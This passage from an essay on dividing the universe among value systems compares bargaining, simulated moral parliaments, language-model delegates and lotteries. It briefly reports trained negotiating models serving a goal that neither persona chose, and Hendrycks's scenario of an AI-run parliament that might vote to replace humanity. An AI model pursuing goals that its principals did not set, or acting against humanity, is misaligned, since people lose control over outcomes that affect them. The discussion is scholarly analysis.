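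Vohra and Ray extend Nash's theory to cover this. They still maximise the product of gains over individual fallbacks, but they rule out any deal if some group could make all its members better off by leaving. In Treutlein's example, this excludes every deal that gives both of the first two players less than 5. If one player's fallback rises, the deal generally shifts in that player's favour, but improving a group's alternative changes nothing until all its members would do better by leaving.

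No group can leave under a sole controller, so an ideal bargain could ignore what groups would get by leaving. The homebodies, Tara and Rui have nothing to offer each other except claims on space that the controller itself will assign. This weakens the argument that people who have more to offer each other should get more, and that the third player is relying on the other two's contributions.

A simulation of a real bargain would have to account for the groups people could form. Ten people can form 1,012 groups of between two and nine members, and the AI would have to estimate what each group could have secured for itself. These estimates depend on each other, because what a group gets by leaving depends on how everyone else regroups. Vohra and Ray show that when groups affect one another in this way, every stable arrangement may be wasteful. If so, the controller would have to waste resources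 deliberately to reproduce the result of the parties' failure to cooperate.

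## Moral parliaments

In a moral parliament, the controller's AI would simulate an assembly whose delegates represent different value systems, let them negotiate and vote, and carry out the result. Any simulated bargain depends on an assumption about what happens if the talks fail. In a parliament, the voting rule determines what happens, because delegates who can't agree still have to vote.

The idea began as advice for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Bostrom described it in a 2009 blog post, using the example of someone with 90 percent credence in egoism and 10 percent in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly favour her own interests. But the utilitarian delegates could give up their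 influence on most issues to win the ones they care about most, so she might also donate part of her income to research on existential risks. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor and admitted that it left a lot open. A later forum post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, described it as "under-specified" and asked readers to help formalise it. Newberry and Ord's report filled in many of the missing rules.

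### From seats to a vote

The controller first assigns the seats. Newberry and Ord give each theory seats in proportion to a person's credence in it, so a parliament of 100 has one delegate for each percentage point of credence. A controller could instead give each view seats in proportion to its number of adherents. Either way, splitting a view into similar versions gives it no advantage, because delegates vote as individuals.

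The delegates then receive a motion, which is a question with a list of possible answers, and negotiate over it. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, add new answers to the list, or agree to support a compromise. Finally, each delegate votes for one answer.

Newberry and Ord recommend proportional-chances voting, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Under ordinary voting, a group with more than half of the seats can ignore everyone else. Proportional chances give a group with 5 percent of the seats a 5 percent chance of imposing something the others hate, so even a large majority has a reason to offer it a deal.

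Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare and want the pie. Thirty also count the welfare of vertebrates and want the linguine, since clams have no backbone. Ten count all animals and want the curry, and twenty simply forbid pork. The theory with the most seats recommends the pie, but Kira thinks the linguine is most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it and most delegates would give something up to avoid the chance of a dish they consider wrong. They concede that the example isn't detailed enough to prove this.

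A drawback of real lotteries is that an option almost everyone rejects will sometimes win. Bostrom's solution, which Newberry and Ord adopt, is to deceive the delegates. They negotiate and vote as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, but the option with the most votes always wins. Members of a real parliament would soon notice, but the deception works here because the delegates are imaginary and we can stipulate what they believe.

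The trick is harder to justify when a controller uses it to divide the universe, because the people whose resources are at stake are real, even though the delegates are still imaginary. The majority could complain that its delegates made concessions to avoid a risk that never existed. If the talks failed, a minority would discover that it had never had any chance. The deception might also fail with realistic delegates, since a simulated delegate that knew as much as a well-read person might have heard of the trick.

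### What the ten people get

Suppose each person in the example has one delegate, so the homebodies have eight seats and Tara and Rui have one each. Suppose also that the homebodies, who didn't mind strange projects filling the distant galaxies in the original example, now mildly dislike the thought. The dislike is slight enough to leave out of the scores.

Under majority rule, the homebodies vote to keep the home unit and forbid both projects, because the projects would mildly annoy them. Tara and Rui have nothing to offer in return for permission, so 99 percent of the universe goes unused. The homebodies score 1, and Tara and Rui each score 0.

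Under proportional chances, the homebodies win the same vote only 80 percent of the time. Tara and Rui each have a 10 percent chance of taking all 100 units, including the home unit. Without a deal, the average scores are 0.8 for the homebodies and 0.1 each for Tara and Rui. A deal that gives the homebodies their home and divides the distant space between Tara and Rui is better for all ten.

| Voting rule | Homebodies | Tara | Rui |
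|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional chances, no deal (average) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Proportional chances, with a deal | 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Delegates expect proportional chances but the most votes win, no deal | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So the voting rule determines whether minorities have any bargaining power, and how much they have depends on the size of the minority and how strongly the homebodies dislike the projects. Let *p* be the homebodies' share of the seats, and let *c* be what they lose if the projects fill all the distant space, on a scale where keeping their home is worth 1. Accepting the deal gives them 1 − *c*. Going to a vote gives them *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, because they keep their home only if they win and have to live with a project if they lose. They do better with the deal when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. With eight seats out of ten, they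 accept unless the projects bother them at least a quarter as much as losing their home would.

That margin is comfortable only because Tara and Rui are a fifth of the population. In Forethought's toy model, they would be only 2 people in 10,000. If everyone else minded both projects, the deal would fail once *c* exceeded 0.0002. The majority might still offer a smaller deal. If *c* were 0.01 and grew in proportion to the space the projects used, the majority would give up at most about 2 percent of the distant space to avoid a vote. Proportional chances protect a minority this small when others are indifferent to its projects, but give it little protection when nearly everyone dislikes them even slightly.

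Majority rule can also shut people out when nobody dislikes their projects. If the three views had equal numbers of seats, any two could outvote the third. The homebodies could join with Tara, take the home unit and give her the other 99. Rui could offer the homebodies nothing they didn't already have, and he could offer Tara only part of what she would get from the homebodies. The homebodies would score 1, Tara 0.99 and Rui 0. If the homebodies had joined with Rui instead, he would have scored 0.99 and Tara 0.

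### Replacing the debate with a formula

Newberry and Ord describe what delegates have reason to do but not which deal they will reach. In the example, Tara could hold out for 80 of the distant units and leave Rui 19, and both would still do better than in a vote. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) settles which deal is reached by treating moral theories as parties to a Nash bargain, weighted by the person's credence in each.

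The formula needs a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories don't literally bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They consider several candidates. One gives each theory the worst result it could get from any available option, or from any efficient option. Another is the average result of letting a randomly drawn theory decide, where each theory's chance of being drawn equals the credence in it. A third is a point fixed independently of the theories, such as doing nothing. They suggest choosing whichever makes the method work best.

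A controller that ran an actual proportional-chances vote would have less freedom, because if the talks failed and every delegate voted for a favourite, the result would be the random draw. In our example, the formula gives scores of 1, 0.495 and 0.495 whether the fallback is the random draw or zero for everyone.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mainly compare their method with maximising expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted averaging that Lloyd also rejects. Unlike averaging, the bargain doesn't need a common scale for the theories. Suppose James is dividing a charitable budget between poverty relief and animal welfare, and each extra dollar to a cause does as much good as the last. Averaging normally gives everything to one cause, as with Lloyd's banker. The bargain instead splits the budget in proportion to his credences if each theory's fallback is its worst result. Many people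 feel strongly drawn to splitting the budget in such cases.

However, the formula depends only on each theory's expected payoff, so it rates splitting the budget no higher than having James toss a weighted coin and give the whole budget to the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be equally happy with the coin. For the same reason, the formula gives the same score to giving Tara and Rui 49.5 units each as to tossing a fair coin for all 99. This should trouble anyone who supports a parliament because it seems cautious.

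Fanaticism is the problem that an unlikely theory can dominate a decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory, as the soul-saving charity could under averaging. Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament resists this because delegates don't get more votes by caring more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt partly agree. Their bargaining approach resists such theories better than averaging does, but an unlikely theory can still dominate if the fallback is much worse for the likely theory than for the unlikely one.

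For example, suppose there are two options, and each theory scores its preferred option 1 and the other 0. One theory has 99 percent credence, but failed talks would score −1,000 by its standards and only −0.01 by the other's. The formula then selects the unlikely theory's preferred option with certainty, because the likely theory's delegates have so much to lose from failure that they accept even their less preferred option. This danger is smaller if the fallback is a random draw weighted by credence, because a theory with 99 percent credence would then have a 99 percent chance of winning the draw if talks failed.

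### One big decision or many small ones

The result also depends on how the controller groups decisions. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. She is torn equally between total utilitarianism, by which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, by which the killing matters far more. The numbers show utilitarianism's score first:

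| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate bargains, the method has her toss a coin for each, and both theories get an average score of 0. If she treats them as one, the utilitarian delegates give way on the killing in return for the donation, and both theories score 9.

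The same thing happens with our ten people. Suppose the controller holds one bargain over the home unit and another over distant space, with each view's worst result as its fallback. The homebodies have eight tenths of the weight, so they get 0.8 of the home unit in the first bargain. In the second, their only preference is to keep space empty, and they use the same weight to leave 79.2 units idle. Tara and Rui each get a tenth of everything, so the homebodies score 0.8 and Tara and Rui score 0.1 each. In a single bargain, the homebodies score 1 and Tara and Rui score 0.495 each, because the homebodies can trade their mild preference about distant space for the home unit they really want.

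Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this as a serious flaw. Nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Newberry and Ord acknowledge the same dilemma. Averaging mostly avoids it, at least when the issues are separable according to every theory. Because of this flaw and the problem about coins, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the bargain is worse than at least one version of averaging. They think fanaticism is the most plausible reason to resist that conclusion.

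The objection is weaker for a sole controller, because it is deciding about nearly everything and has an AI that may be able to handle a very large bargain. But a controller that released space in stages, with a new vote at each stage, would lose some of the benefit unless delegates could make binding promises about later votes.

### Teaching an agent to vote

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes simple agents that had to act on two moral theories at once. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and each theory had its own reward. The utilitarian reward counted everyone harmed, while the deontological reward counted only harm the agent caused. The tasks were versions of the trolley problem on a small grid, where a runaway trolley would hit *X* people unless the agent intervened.

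Under their first method, Nash voting, each theory has a voter with a limited budget, which it spends for or against actions. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, where no voter can do better by changing only its own strategy, not to the Nash bargaining solution. In the basic task, the agent could divert the trolley to hit one bystander instead. The theory with more credence won regardless of *X*, because both voters spent their whole budgets. The agent therefore did not divert more readily as *X* grew, as one would expect it to. When one budget had to cover two trolley problems, and the stakes of the second were unknown, the voters saved some votes in low-stakes cases and the agent became somewhat sensitive to *X*.

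A second task added a compromise. Pushing a large man onto the track scored −1 for utilitarianism and −4 for deontology. Diverting the trolley into two people scored −2 and −1, and doing nothing scored −*X* and 0. Nash voting almost never chose the diversion. We would expect this from the ten-person example, since the highest vote wins and the voters can't make deals.

Their second method, variance voting, doesn't let anyone vote tactically. The AI estimates how good each action is by each theory's standards, rescales the estimates so that both theories' scores vary equally on average, and adds them up, weighted by its credence in each theory. This agent responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close. Newberry and Ord similarly note that they can stipulate away the incentive to misrepresent preferences, which most voting systems create. Both solutions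 work only if the AI already knows what each view values, because if it has to ask the view's adherents, they can lie.

Variance voting had its own weakness, which Ecoffet and Lehman showed by adding a "doomsday" action that scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The agent never chose this action, but its presence often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The −300 increased the spread of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and several hardly counted after rescaling. Adding the action did not affect Nash voting in this test.

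These were toy problems with two theories and a few actions. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) develops a more general framework for planning with several theories, in which stakeholders can rank some theories above others. A controller should be wary of such rankings. If a lower-ranked theory matters only when the options are tied under the higher-ranked ones, its delegates have as little to bargain with as Tara has under majority rule.

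### Controlling the agenda

The doomsday result suggests that someone who can add options to the list may be able to manipulate the outcome by adding one that nobody wants.

The Nash bargain can have this weakness too. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah is choosing which charity project to fund and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all animals and one that counts only humans. Cash transfers score 10 by both theories. Leaflets promoting veganism score 20 by the first theory and 0 by the second, and a plan to eradicate a disease scores 15 and 9. A proposal to inject rats with random chemicals in the hope of curing migraines scores −50 and 0.

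Suppose the credences are equal and each theory's fallback is its worst score among all the proposals. Without the rat study, the fallbacks are 10 and 0, and the disease plan wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the rat study changes the fallbacks to −50 and 0, and cash transfers win by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585. The humans-only theory gains a point because someone submitted a cruel proposal that Abdullah was never going to fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose taking the worst score among efficient options only, which excludes the rat study. A controller would need a safeguard like this because a list of possible futures will contain many atrocities.

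The order of votes can also matter. Suppose three theories have a third of the seats each. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins. Newberry and Ord present this cycle, a version of the Condorcet paradox, as a major theoretical defect of their approach. A single vote on all three options avoids the need for an order, but someone still has to decide which options to include.

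In our scenario, the controller sets the agenda. It could leave the Milky Way deal off the list of options and hold the vote before a delegate proposed it. It could also hold separate votes on issues that delegates would have wanted to trade against each other. It could do all this without lying about anyone's values or changing how seats are allocated. The best protection is probably to let every delegation add options and to put all the options into one vote.

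Letting delegates propose anything creates a further problem under proportional chances. A delegation with a tenth of the seats could threaten to vote for a future full of torture unless the others made concessions. The others might concede a great deal to avoid a one-in-ten chance of something far worse than extinction. Majority rule doesn't have this weakness, since a tenth of the votes can't pass a proposal. A controller that uses proportional chances should therefore exclude some options from the start, even though this imposes part of its own morality on the parliament.

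The controller also chooses which delegates sit in the parliament. It could include delegates for animals, for people not yet born, or for moral views that nobody holds yet, and each choice would change who could form a majority or win the lottery. If seats are allocated in proportion to credence, a controller confident in its own view would give that view most of the seats. Newberry and Ord admit that fully specifying a parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

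### Delegates made from language models

Language models can simulate the debate itself. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023), an early design, proposes delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, each made of three models. One writes an answer, another edits the other delegates' answers to suit its delegate's theory, and the last scores every answer from 0 to 1. Asked how twenty castaways should divide scarce food, the utilitarian delegate might first favour those who can contribute most to the group. After the other two delegates edit its answer, people get as much food as they need to be productive and have a moral duty to donate any extra.

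The answer with the highest credence-weighted total score wins, which makes the final step closer to averaging than to proportional-chances voting. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, not whether the delegates could negotiate. The scoring had a 57.3 percent lower error measure than a simpler prompt that asked for a single score.

More recent systems do run deliberations, and a common problem is that the delegates agree too much. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes an "AI Council" in which models with different assigned values judge policy options. In 120 deliberations on two policy questions, the models tended to pick the same option whatever values they were assigned. Using a different model for each set of values reduced the concentration of first choices on a child welfare question from 70.9 to 46.1 percent. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger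 ones may keep to their assigned values better. It is also unclear how much of the new disagreement came from the assigned values rather than from differences between the models.

Discussion can also shift verdicts. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) had models discuss moral cases until they reached a consensus and then rate the decision privately from 1 to 7. Groups gave more utilitarian verdicts than models working alone. In a parliament, that would act like extra seats for the utilitarians. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that the format of the debate and the order of speakers affected the verdicts. Some models revised their judgments in only 0.6 to 3.1 percent of cases, while others did so in 28 to 41 percent. A controller that gave Tara a model that rarely revises its judgments and Rui one that often does would favour Tara,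 perhaps without knowing it.

Training might produce more faithful delegates. *MoralReason* (2025) used 680 ambiguous scenarios to train models to reason as utilitarians, deontologists or virtue ethicists, and reports that they could apply these frameworks to new cases. But most people don't hold a textbook theory. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with human judgments on 1,618 real moral dilemmas. The models matched people well where people largely agreed but much worse where they disagreed, and disagreement is what a parliament is meant to handle.

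A delegate that negotiates better may not represent its constituents better. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains pairs of models with conflicting personas to resolve moral dilemmas through dialogue. The training rewards them for outcomes that promote "Collective Agency," meaning the continual expansion of agency. The resulting model resolves conflicts much better than a model trained alone. But both models learn to serve that goal, which neither persona chose. Homebodies' delegates trained this way might give up the garden because their training rewarded expansion.

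The voting rule can make up for some of these failings. *Generative AI voting* (2026) studied models that vote on behalf of people who abstain, and found that fair, proportional ways of combining votes still worked well despite the models' biases and inconsistencies. This is more encouraging for large electorates, where many small errors may cancel out, than for Tara, who has one delegate.

A moral parliament would not be safe even if its delegates represented their theories perfectly. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines a powerful AI that follows a parliament with 40 percent utilitarians, 30 percent Kantians and 30 percent virtue ethicists. The utilitarians might want to replace humanity with digital minds that use resources more efficiently. The Kantians firmly oppose killing people but don't much care how happy they are. The two delegations could agree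 to keep humans alive and make their lives as good as possible. Hendrycks thinks a parliament would probably make catastrophe less likely but wouldn't guarantee that an AI will be good for us. In his example, people survive because the Kantians have enough seats to demand it. If a controller thought Kantianism was a mistake and gave it no seats, the parliament might vote to replace humanity under the same procedure.

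## Lotteries

Under proportional-chances voting, delegates negotiate because they fear the draw that follows. A controller could skip the negotiation and have the AI choose one person at random, with equal chances for everyone, and carry out that person's favourite outcome. Economists call this random dictatorship. It requires no theory of how bargaining ends and no common scale for comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and the AI only has to find out what one person wants.

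The controller still has to decide how many names to draw and what each winner gets. It could also give tickets to value systems instead of people, but it would then have to decide how much weight each one gets, as it would if it gave them shares.

### Ways to hold the draw

In the simplest lottery, one winner takes everything. In our example, this gives average scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the same as a proportional-chances vote without a deal. Equal shares per person gave those scores for certain, whereas a lottery leaves one view with a score of 1 and the other two with 0. If a homebody wins, the 99 distant units go unused.

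The controller can reduce the waste by drawing again for whatever the winner leaves. If a homebody wins, the AI keeps drawing until it reaches someone who wants distant space, and that person is equally likely to be Tara or Rui. Tara's expected score is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.496,

and Rui's is the same. The homebodies stay at 0.8, because they still have a one-in-five chance of losing their home to someone who values it no more than any other unit. Setting the home unit aside before the draw would remove that risk and cost Tara and Rui only 0.001 each, though it would bring back the incentive to pose as someone with small needs.

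The AI could also divide everything among many winners. It could draw *k* names, putting each one back before the next draw, and give 1/*k* of everything for each draw won, or it could hold a separate draw for every unit of space. Tara's average score is still 0.1 either way, but her actual score is likely to be much closer to it. If she has a chance *p* of winning each of *k* draws, the standard deviation of her score, which measures how far it typically differs from the average, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). With *p* = 0.1, that is 0.3 for one draw, 0.03 for a hundred and 0.003 for ten thousand. As the number of draws grows, her result approaches an equal share.

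| Design | Homebodies: average | Homebodies: standard deviation | Tara: average | Tara: standard deviation | Idle units on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One winner | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 79.2 |
| One winner, then further draws for unused units | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.496 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 winners share everything | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 79.2 |
| A separate draw for each of the 100 units | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 79.2 |

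Separate draws don't make the homebodies any safer, because they care only about their home unit, and a single draw still decides who gets it. Their risk shrinks only if the winners divide that unit as well as distant space.

At the real scale of 20 billion galaxies and 8 billion people, a separate draw for each galaxy would give each person 2.5 galaxies on average, but about 8 percent of people, some 660 million, would win none. The randomness would barely affect the shares of large groups. Adherents of a view held by one in every 10,000 people would together win 2 million galaxies on average, with a standard deviation of only about 1,400.

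### Who minds a gamble

On a linear view, a guaranteed tenth of all resources is worth 0.1, and so is a one-in-ten chance of getting everything (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1). On a satiable view that is fully satisfied by a thousandth of all resources, the guaranteed tenth is worth 1. The gamble is worth only 0.1, because winning everything can't be worth more than 1. Even a guaranteed thousandth is better on this view than a 99 percent chance of everything, which is worth 0.99.

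This difference does not appear in the ten-person example. The homebodies want one particular unit, and equal shares give them four fifths of it. Because their score is proportional to the part they hold, they rate four fifths of a home the same as an 80 percent chance of a whole one. If four fifths of a home were nearly as good as a whole one, they would prefer the guaranteed share.

Some views lie between the two types. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers parties whose utility grows with the logarithm of their resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount of utility. Going from 50 to 90 percent of everything still matters to them, but less than it would if their utility were linear in resources. They too would choose a guaranteed share over a gamble with the same average share.

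A linear view has to accept some extreme gambles. In a lottery with 8 billion tickets, a one-in-8-billion chance of all 20 billion galaxies is worth the same on average, to a linear view, as two and a half galaxies for certain. Many people who think of their values as linear would find it fanatical to treat these as equal, but *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that rejecting every such verdict also causes serious problems. The controller doesn't have to settle this, because satiable views prefer the guaranteed share and linear views lose nothing by taking it, so someone would need a special reason to want the gamble.

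### When one winner does better than many

One such reason is a high fixed cost. Suppose Tara's project needs 20 units of machinery before it produces anything, so *t* units are worth (*t* − 20)/80 to her when *t* is above 20, and nothing otherwise. Ten guaranteed units are now worthless to her, while a one-in-ten chance of all 100 is still worth 0.1. If she and Rui split the distant space evenly, her 49.5 units are worth 0.37, while a coin toss for all 99 is worth 0.49. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* would call her convex over this range, because the graph of her utility bends upward there.

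*When should you use lotteries* (Roy 2020) makes a similar argument about a person whose motives conflict. Someone who is 1 percent altruistic might do more good with a 20 percent chance of devoting 5 percent of her life to altruism than by devoting 1 percent for certain, because research takes a lot of time before it produces anything useful. Roy thinks the argument probably fails for people who are 30 to 90 percent altruistic, since extra time is worth less to them, and gives the analysis only a 50 percent chance of being roughly right. The same caution applies to galaxies, because even a project that needs a whole galaxy's worth of equipment to get started would use a trivial share of what a group expecting two million galaxies would have.

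Projects can also reduce each other's value. If Rui's and Tara's projects each halve the other's value just by existing, splitting the distant space gives each person 0.2475, while a coin toss for all of it gives each 0.495 on average. The donor who paid for both births and contraception had a worse version of this problem, and two religions that each got half of a holy site would have one too.

A controller can capture most of these gains without forcing anyone to gamble. It could give everyone a guaranteed share and let people stake their shares against each other, so the homebodies would keep their home and Tara and Rui could still toss their coin. Roy notes that such lotteries require participants to commit in advance, because the loser will want to back out. An AI that can enforce contracts across the universe could make that commitment binding.

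### Why nobody gains by lying

In random dictatorship, a voter's ballot matters only if the AI draws it, and then it alone decides the outcome. She therefore does best to name her true favourite, whatever she expects other people to write.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which other schemes give voters no reason to lie. In the schemes he considered, each voter ranks a finite list of options without ties, and the ballots together determine each option's chance of winning. Voters judge lotteries by expected utility, and the scheme must be strategyproof whatever their preferences are. He proved that every such scheme is a random mixture of two kinds of procedure. In one kind, only one voter's ballot affects the result. The other kind restricts the result to two fixed options, which the voters might choose between by majority vote.

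The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose a voter swaps two neighbouring options on her ballot, moving B above A. In a strategyproof scheme, this can only shift probability from A to B. If it shifted probability the other way, or changed the chances of some other option, a voter with suitable preferences could gain by lying.
2. The amount that shifts is the sum of two parts. One depends only on her own ballot, and the other depends on how the voters rank A against B.
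3. Gibbard can therefore break the whole scheme into pieces that each respond to one voter, and pieces that each decide between two options.
4. Now add a mild efficiency condition, that an option never wins if everyone prefers some other option to it. If there are at least three options, this eliminates the pieces that decide between two, because everyone might prefer another option to both.
5. Only a lottery over voters remains, and the same condition requires it to carry out the chosen voter's favourite.

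Gibbard credits the result in the last two steps to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. The result means that, under these conditions, the controller can only use random dictatorship and can vary only how many tickets each person gets.

Gibbard lists drawing a ballot from a hat among his "unattractive examples," and he considers it grossly defective to ignore all ballots but one. One defect of the draw is that it misses compromises. Suppose Tara and Rui discover a hybrid project that each rates 60 percent as good as their own. A coin toss between their favourites is worth only 50 percent to each, so both would prefer the hybrid, but the draw never selects it because neither ranks it first. Gibbard proved that, with at least three options, the only strategyproof schemes that never miss such compromises are those that make one voter a permanent dictator.

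Gibbard's main theorem also assumes that voters have no ties, but the homebodies don't care who gets the 99 distant units. He discusses a dictator who leaves some options tied and a "prime henchman" who then chooses among them. Neither can gain by lying. Further draws for unused space work the same way, except that chance decides who goes first. This wastes nothing in our example, because no single use of a unit serves two views. In other cases it can be wasteful, and so can the alternatives. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no version of random dictatorship that allows ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a considerably weaker definition of strategyproofness.

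### What honesty costs

The conflict is easiest to see when people either approve or disapprove of each project and want as much as possible to go to the ones they approve of. Suppose five people each control 20 of 100 units of space, which can become gardens, cities, oceans or temples. Ann approves of gardens and oceans, Ben of gardens and temples, Cleo of cities and oceans, Dan of cities and temples, and Eve only of gardens. This case is from *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021), with the names and scale changed.

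| Rule | Gardens | Cities | Oceans | Temples | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most popular project gets everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cleo and Dan get nothing |
| Each person's 20 units go to the most popular project she approves of | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | Wasteful |
| The AI maximises the product of everyone's utilities | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | Ann can gain by lying |

The middle row is wasteful because a different mix would help Eve without hurting anyone else. Converting the oceans into gardens and the temples into cities would make 70 units of gardens and 30 of cities. Ann and Ben would still have 70 units they like, and Cleo and Dan would still have 30, while Eve would rise from 60 to 70.

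The Nash product in the last row avoids this waste, but Ann can exploit it. If she reports her preferences honestly, she gets 60 units she likes. If she claims to like only oceans, the AI creates 33.3 units each of gardens and oceans and 16.7 each of cities and temples, which gives her 66.7 units she likes. She gains because Ben and Eve still secure the gardens, so her own influence can go to the oceans.

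In *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005) proved that no rule that treats people and options evenhandedly can be efficient and strategyproof while also guaranteeing each of *n* people a utility of at least 1/*n*. They conjectured a stronger impossibility, which Brandt and colleagues proved. With at least four options and six people, no efficient and strategyproof rule guarantees everyone a utility above zero. The proof works through more than 300 sets of ballots. The result holds even if strategyproofness only has to rule out lies that get the liar everything she wants.

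The conflict can disappear in small cases. *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* (Duddy, 2015) considers a guarantee that gives every group a fair chance that at least one member will like the result. This guarantee is compatible with efficiency and strategyproofness if there are at most four parties or at most three possible outcomes. A controller that recognised only three value systems might therefore avoid the conflict, but one that recognised thousands would not.

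Giving people separate pieces of space doesn't always help. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (2026) considers two people dividing something whose parts differ, like a cake with fruit at one end. Each person has a point that cuts it into two halves they value equally. If the tastes people might have allow three or more different halfway points, no rule can be strategyproof and efficient and also ensure that neither person envies the other, though a rule can have any two of these properties. Tara and Rui avoid the problem only if the AI already knows that each of them values every unit equally.

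A controller therefore has to give something up, and it could accept some waste. The rule in the middle row is a variant of random dictatorship. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) shows that this rule is strategyproof and gives like-minded people influence in proportion to their numbers, and finds that it wastes little when few people take part. The paper also describes a way to discourage lying by keeping people out of anything they claimed to dislike. If Ann said she disliked gardens, the AI would bar her from them. With this threat in place, nobody can gain by lying under a rule that first helps the worst-off person as much as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. But the threat works only on people who want to use a place, and Tara wants her project to exist whether or not she ever sees it. Helping the worst-off first also gives a million people who agree no more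 weight than one person with the same view.

The alternative is to tolerate some lying. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, proved that a lie can at most double the liar's utility under the Nash product. For three other rules, the possible gain grows with the number of voters or projects. They also showed that no rule with the same fairness guarantee can have a limit lower than doubling. In their experiments, someone could gain by lying under the Nash product in nearly every case, but the gain was always small. Ann gains 11 percent. This makes the Nash product look better than random dictatorship for a controller that expects some lying but strongly wants to avoid missing a good compromise. The limit doesn't cover someone who registers as two parties.

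### Extra tickets, rigged draws and second tries

Random dictatorship doesn't stop Tara from copying herself to gain tickets, as she could under equal shares per person. Gibbard's theorem assumes a fixed list of voters, so it doesn't rule this out. Ninety copies of Tara could all vote honestly and still cast ninety ballots for her project.

The controller can cheat too, and cheating is hard to detect in a single draw. If Tara wins a one-winner draw, nobody can tell whether she was lucky or the controller preferred her project. Cheating would be easier to detect over a hundred separate draws. Tara should win about ten of them, so if she won 40, ten standard deviations above her average, observers could safely conclude that someone had rigged the draws.

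A controller that would never rig a draw might still repeat one. Suppose it allows itself one redraw if either Tara's project or Rui's wins, because it dislikes both. The homebodies' chance of winning rises from 80 to 96 percent, and Tara's falls from 10 to 2 percent. Each draw is fair on its own, so the controller could tell itself that it had been fair, even though the option to redraw changed the overall odds.

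Roy suggests that holding a lottery in public may help people stick to the result. That works for a donor with a reputation to protect, but nobody can punish a sole controller. Roy also suggests using a quantum event for the draw. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every result then happens in some branch of reality. An altruistic controller that ignored a result it disliked could expect its counterparts in other branches to do the same, including where its own favourite won. Roy concedes that this gives an egoist no reason to abide by the lottery.

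### Is a fair chance enough?

The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If several people have equal claims to something that only one of them can have, a lottery at least gives each of them a chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the thing itself. This is a good argument for drawing lots over the Temple Mount but a poor one for the universe, because people can divide up the galaxies and so meet every claim in part.

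The legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar proposed choosing representatives by lottery voting, in which one randomly drawn ballot decides the winner in each district. *Lottery Voting* (2010), a blog post on Gibbard's theorem, calls Amar's 1984 article the most notable philosophical discussion of the idea. The philosopher Ben Saunders has argued that lottery voting is as democratic as majority rule, since political equality can mean an equal chance of deciding the result. Lotteries also let a permanent minority win occasionally, which may never happen under majority rule.

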